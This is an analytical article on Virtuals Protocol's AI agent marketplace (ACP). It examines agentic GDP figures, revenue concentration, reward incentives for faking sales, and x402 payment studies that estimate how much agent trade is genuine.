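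Teng didn't define volume, so the exact proportions are unknown. Earnings better measure what customers paid for services, but he didn't break them down by cluster or say how much came from people and how much from other agents.

### What a study of investment agents found

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* gives a more detached view of the hedge fund's central agent. Yu and colleagues started with about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects that had traded between October 2024 and November 2025, plus 182 that had raised venture capital. They identified 1,035 that offered trading or investment services on blockchains and chose ten of these for closer study, favouring large projects and a mix of strategies. They also interviewed core contributors at Virtuals and at ElizaOS, a separate framework for building agents.

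Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Axelrod was one of them, while AIXBT, which the hedge fund used for ideas, only gave advice. The Virtuals team told the researchers that most agents on its platform were basic connections to other software, with "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The team also said that successful trading agents needed founders who understood trading. The admission is credible because a company has little reason to understate its own product. But the team was describing the platform in general, and the clusters could still have included a few advanced agents.

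Axelrod's token reached a peak total value of about $22.7 million on 21 May 2025. The treasury wallet the researchers examined never held more than $2,244, so the token's peak value was about 10,100 times the treasury's. For Vader, the figures were $142.6 million and $27,470, a ratio of about 5,200. For major financial protocols on blockchains, the equivalent ratio is below one. Axelrod's token peaked before ACP opened to early adopters in June, so its buyers had no record of the agent's work on the live network to judge.

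The $2,244 doesn't show how much money Axelrod managed for customers, because a treasury holds a project's own assets and customers' deposits may sit in other wallets. A public wallet also can't show whether an AI model or a person started a trade. Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of the ten projects traded autonomously, even when they could inspect the wallets. The claim that Axelrod ran a fund without people is therefore unproven, but it may still be true.

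The study's best-known result, that token holders collectively lost $191.7 million, comes from 11 projects on Solana and doesn't cover Virtuals. Yu and colleagues left out Virtuals agents because buyers must first acquire VIRTUAL, which makes it hard to tell who holds that token to invest in a particular agent.

The researchers have ties to the industry they studied. Jay Yu and Danning Sui are affiliated with Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Amy Zhao with Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. They treat the poor results as signs of an immature market and say the underlying model isn't inherently flawed. The figures for Axelrod don't depend on that optimistic interpretation.

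### The clusters after 2025

The hedge fund still appeared in promotional writing in 2026. *Building a Virtual Nation*, the history Decentralised.co wrote with Virtuals, says a cluster of agents was running an autonomous hedge fund around the clock, but doesn't list its members, trades or returns. In November 2025, *Exploring the Innovative Agentic Fund of Funds by Virtuals Protocol* (Miller, 2025) described a new product in which Butler moved deposits between platforms to seek the best interest rate. The product overlaps with Mamo's part of the hedge fund, though Miller doesn't present it as a replacement.

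As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of either cluster's results or of Virtuals formally closing them. For the media house, there are not even any claims from after 2025 that it was still operating. A later Tiger Research report on Virtuals focuses on identity and payments for agents and on robotics.

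## The totals reported in 2026 and the evidence on whether agents were trading

On 13 February 2026, Virtuals launched the Revenue Network, which offered up to $1 million a month to agents that performed well on ACP. In its press release, republished by TechIntelPro as *Virtuals Protocol Launches Revenue Network for AI Agent Commerce* (2026), the company said the money would come from its own revenue and put the "agentic GDP" (aGDP) of its agents at more than $470 million.

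Other publications soon gave more precise totals. BingX's *What Is Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)*, a guide from a crypto exchange, reports 1.77 million completed jobs and $479 million of aGDP as of late February. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, gave the same two figures for March and added that agents had earned $1.16 million in total. According to BlockEden.xyz's *AGDP Is Eating TVL* (2026), the aGDP figure came from a dashboard that Virtuals updated. The job and earnings figures probably came from it too. Several publications repeated these numbers, which seem to come from a single measurement.

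If the three totals cover the same jobs, the average job added about $271 to aGDP and earned the agent about $0.66, or 24 cents for every $100 of aGDP.

### What aGDP counts

In 2025, Cerebral Valley described agentic GDP as a measure of "how much revenue agents can create". By that definition, the total in early 2026 would have been $1.16 million. The $479 million makes sense only if agentic GDP also includes money that agents handle for their customers.

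*AI Agent Economic Infrastructure Research Report (Part 1)* (2026), by OKX Ventures, the investment arm of a crypto exchange, found that aGDP was essentially the value of the transactions that agents processed. aGDP can therefore count the same money again each time an agent moves it, as the 2025 volume figures probably did. A country's GDP would count only the agent's fees, because GDP measures production, and a broker who sells someone $10,000 of shares hasn't produced $10,000 of goods or services.

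According to OKX Ventures, a single agent, Ethy AI, accounted for $218 million of aGDP, or 45.5% of the total. The top three agents, all of which carried out trades for customers, accounted for $407 million, or 84.9%. The platform had launched more than 18,000 agents, and all the others together accounted for about $72 million. Ethy AI kept 0.26% of the money it handled, or $26 on a $10,000 swap. The K-pop-themed agent Luna kept nearly 100%, so its aGDP was close to its income.

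If Ethy AI charged 0.26% throughout, it would have earned about $567,000 on its $218 million. That is nearly half of the $1.16 million that all agents had reportedly earned, so revenue may have been about as concentrated as aGDP.

OKX has a commercial interest here. In June 2026 it opened its own marketplace where agents can hire one another, which a company representative compared to the freelancing site Upwork, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). But OKX Ventures also praised Virtuals' network effects and role in setting standards, and the percentages OKX Ventures gave match its dollar figures. No one appears to have independently checked those dollar figures.

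The definition also matters for judging Virtuals' targets. Teng's reported target was $100 million in agent-to-agent revenue by the first quarter of 2026, though its exact wording is unconfirmed. Even if every buyer had been an agent, total revenue of $1.16 million would be about 1% of that. If he meant aGDP, Virtuals had already reached almost five times the target.

For 2026, Virtuals aimed to raise aGDP from over $300 million to an annual rate of over $3 billion, according to BlockEden.xyz. If agents earned 24 cents per $100 of aGDP, reaching that target would bring them about $7.3 million a year. Virtuals could also get much closer to the target if a few trading agents moved more money, even if no other service gained a customer.

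### Paying agents to earn revenue

The Revenue Network's maximum payout of $1 million a month equaled 86% of all the revenue agents had reportedly earned from customers since ACP began.

Virtuals promised to reward agents for "measurable economic output", which gives their owners an incentive to fake sales. An owner could hire their own agent from a second wallet. OKX Ventures says 90% of each payment goes to the agent's wallet, so each fake dollar of revenue would cost the owner 10 cents plus transaction fees. Suppose Virtuals pays out the full $1 million a month in proportion to revenue. If agents reported $2 million of revenue in a month, each dollar would earn a 50-cent reward, and the owner would make almost 40 cents on each fake dollar. Under these assumptions, faking sales would remain profitable until reported revenue approached $10 million a month. Virtuals may use a formula that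 guards against this, for example by excluding linked wallets.

People who trade agent tokens would pay for most of these rewards. *Virtuals Protocol – Growing Agentic GDP* (Farrell, 2026), a June update that Virtuals commissioned from Fundstrat, puts the company's total revenue from ACP since the protocol began at about $452,000. That would cover two weeks of the maximum payout. The launchpad's 1% trading fee was still the company's largest source of revenue.

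The timing suggests that the Revenue Network didn't create most of the activity. Farrell reports that completed jobs peaked at nearly 414,000 in January, before the scheme started. But Virtuals was already planning to give free tokens to active ACP users in 2025, so some clients may have placed jobs to earn those instead.

Daily users reached a record of about 1,321 in March. If the 414,000 jobs are a monthly total, ACP completed about 13,400 a day in January for fewer than 1,321 users, or more than ten jobs per user. Software that regularly buys data could easily produce this pattern, as could a few people trying to collect rewards.

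### The totals in the summer of 2026

Farrell reports that agents had brought in about $4.5 million in gross fees by late June, and that activity had weakened during the second quarter. *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* (2026), a mid-August market analysis, gives the same total from about 2.5 million jobs, or $1.80 per job. Its figures come from Virtuals' dashboard.

If revenue grew to this total from the $1.16 million reported for March, the roughly 730,000 additional jobs must have brought in $3.3 million, or about $4.60 each, seven times the earlier average. Customers may have bought more valuable services after ACP v2 launched in April, or the two revenue figures may measure different things, such as fees before and after deductions. The Revenue Network could also have paid out around $3 million or $4 million over the same months, so even a real increase in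 fees might partly reflect agents trading to earn rewards.

The total then barely moved between late June and mid-August. In the history it wrote with Virtuals, Decentralised.co claims that ACP processes over $1 million a month in transactions between agents. If that money were fees, the total should have grown by more than $1.5 million over that period. Unless one of the figures was out of date, most of the $1 million was probably customers' capital passing through jobs.

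Trading in agents' tokens remained far larger than trade in their services. The August analysis puts token trading at $15.24 billion since the platform began, more than $3,300 for every dollar that agents earned from jobs. In July, Virtuals began launching agents on a new blockchain from the brokerage Robinhood, and token trading surged. By the second week of August, daily volume had fallen 83% from its peak week, which suggests that buyers had wanted the new tokens more than the agents' services.

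### What researchers found in x402 payments

As of early December 2026, no independent study of ACP's jobs appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from x402, a separate protocol that Coinbase introduced so that software could pay for individual web requests. An agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in USDC, and a company called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. x402 has no escrow or evaluator.

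In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million in total, over 280 days from September 2025 to June 2026. They then tried to work out how many of the payments went to somebody independent of the payer.

The usual signs of fake trading didn't help much. On an exchange, thousands of identical payments around the clock would look suspicious, but an AI agent that buys data for a tenth of a cent behaves in just this way. So the researchers looked at whether money left the payer's control. They traced who had funded each wallet and where recipients sent their money, and put wallets with the same distinctive source of funds into one group. They also grouped wallets whose addresses shared an unlikely pattern of characters. They then sorted the payments as follows:

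| Category | Share of payments | Share of value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed within a completely closed wallet group |
| Internal | 63.78% | 16.82% | Payer and recipient belonged to the same group, but some money left it |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | The researchers found no group containing both payer and recipient |

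Three wallets made almost all the payments from a wallet to itself, in November 2025. They made 27 million such payments and stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets started with $40 or $50 each and made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet. That wallet received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the original funder. Ling and colleagues were cautious in classing these payments as internal because the remaining $6,917 left the group.

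Linked wallets don't prove fraud. A legitimate custodian, a company that manages wallets for its customers, might fund thousands of them from a single account. Payments between those wallets might correspond to real purchases that the blockchain doesn't record, but they would still be one company's bookkeeping and wouldn't show that independent agents were trading.

Ling and colleagues estimate that independent trade totalled between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure, which is less than half the headline value, includes every payment they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower figure includes only unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue. It may be too low because real services can operate without a listing, or too high because a seller could have paid itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it.

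Faking payments was cheap. The transaction fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, and the facilitators paid them. Public rankings of services by number of payments gave operators a reason to inflate their counts. Activity fell sharply when the largest facilitator introduced a fee on 1 January 2026, although some large operators were winding down at around the same time.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days ending in early August. In total, 16,892 buyers paid 84,314 sellers $639,049, or about 5 cents per payment. Jin and colleagues see a market for small, repeated services, but they counted every valid payment from a known facilitator, regardless of who controlled the wallets. Their total averages about 388,000 payments a day. Ling and colleagues found that a single pair of wallets raised the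 daily count by about 395,000 when it became active in June. If that pair stayed active, it could account for most of the payments in the later count.

None of these percentages apply directly to ACP. Its 10% charge makes large fake sales more expensive than on x402, where the money can circulate almost for free. But very small jobs cost little on ACP too, and Virtuals has rewarded activity, so a count of 2.5 million jobs is weak evidence of demand unless somebody checks who controlled the wallets.

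Researchers could adapt the same method to ACP, because each job leaves a public record of the client's and provider's wallets. They could check whether clients and providers had a common funder, and whether providers sent their earnings back to their clients. They could also look for subcontracting. If agents are hiring other agents, many providers should spend part of their income on further jobs. Ling and colleagues found almost no chains of this kind on x402, where payments mostly flowed from many wallets into a few central ones. Honest data sellers could also produce that pattern, but it doesn't much resemble the supply chains Teng described.

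### The case for real trade

Some of the trade on ACP is probably real. Decentralised.co reports that agents hire one another for graphic design, research reports, video production and code audits. In one example, an agent makes a marketing poster to a detailed brief, and a separate quality-control agent approves or rejects it. The seller can lose its fee if the poster is rejected, so this resembles ordinary commerce more than moving a customer's tokens does. Decentralised.co doesn't say how often agents do such jobs or who ultimately pays for the posters.

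Its best examples of income involve human customers. Felix Craft, a business run by AI, has made $200,000 selling information products online, more than it earned from trading in its token. Another, KellyClaudeAI, has released 19 iPhone apps without human developers. These cases suggest AI agents can make things people will pay for, but they aren't examples of agents trading with one another.

The market is also young. ACP's public beta opened in July 2025, and its second version came out only in April 2026. Many marketplaces subsidise their first sellers, so the Revenue Network isn't suspicious in itself. A good test would be whether agents kept their customers after the rewards stopped.

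More than 2,000 agents had joined ACP by the time its second version launched, according to Farrell. But Decentralised.co reports that Virtuals acknowledges the seller side of the marketplace is nearly empty, which suggests that few of those agents offer anything others want to buy. Decentralised.co adds that the vast majority of activity is still internal and that outside revenue is mostly a hope.

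Virtuals also hopes that robots will use ACP. Its robotics division has more than 30 humanoid robots and promotes the idea of machines paying one another for services. A reported July 2026 integration with peaq, a blockchain for machines, would fit this plan. But *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* found no significant robotics revenue by mid-August and no sign that robots contributed much to payments on ACP.

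### Agents that shop for people

Agents that shop for people became more prominent in late 2026, notably with the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet in November. When ChatGPT buys someone a pair of shoes, the buyer is a person and the seller is a shop, so no agent has hired another. Growth in this kind of shopping is therefore little evidence about demand for ACP.

It may even weaken the case for a separate payment system. OKX Ventures argues that ordinary payment networks and virtual cards are good enough as long as agents act within limits that people set. Customers can also dispute a card payment after an agent makes a mistake, while a completed blockchain payment is final. Escrow protects the customer only until the evaluator approves the work. OKX Ventures expects open blockchain payments to become necessary once agents run their own economic affairs, but in March 2026 it found almost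 none that did.

ACP's totals mix the two kinds of trade, because a job that Butler places for a person can look the same onchain as one an agent decided to buy for itself. Even if all 2.5 million jobs were genuine, the total wouldn't show how many began with an agent's decision.
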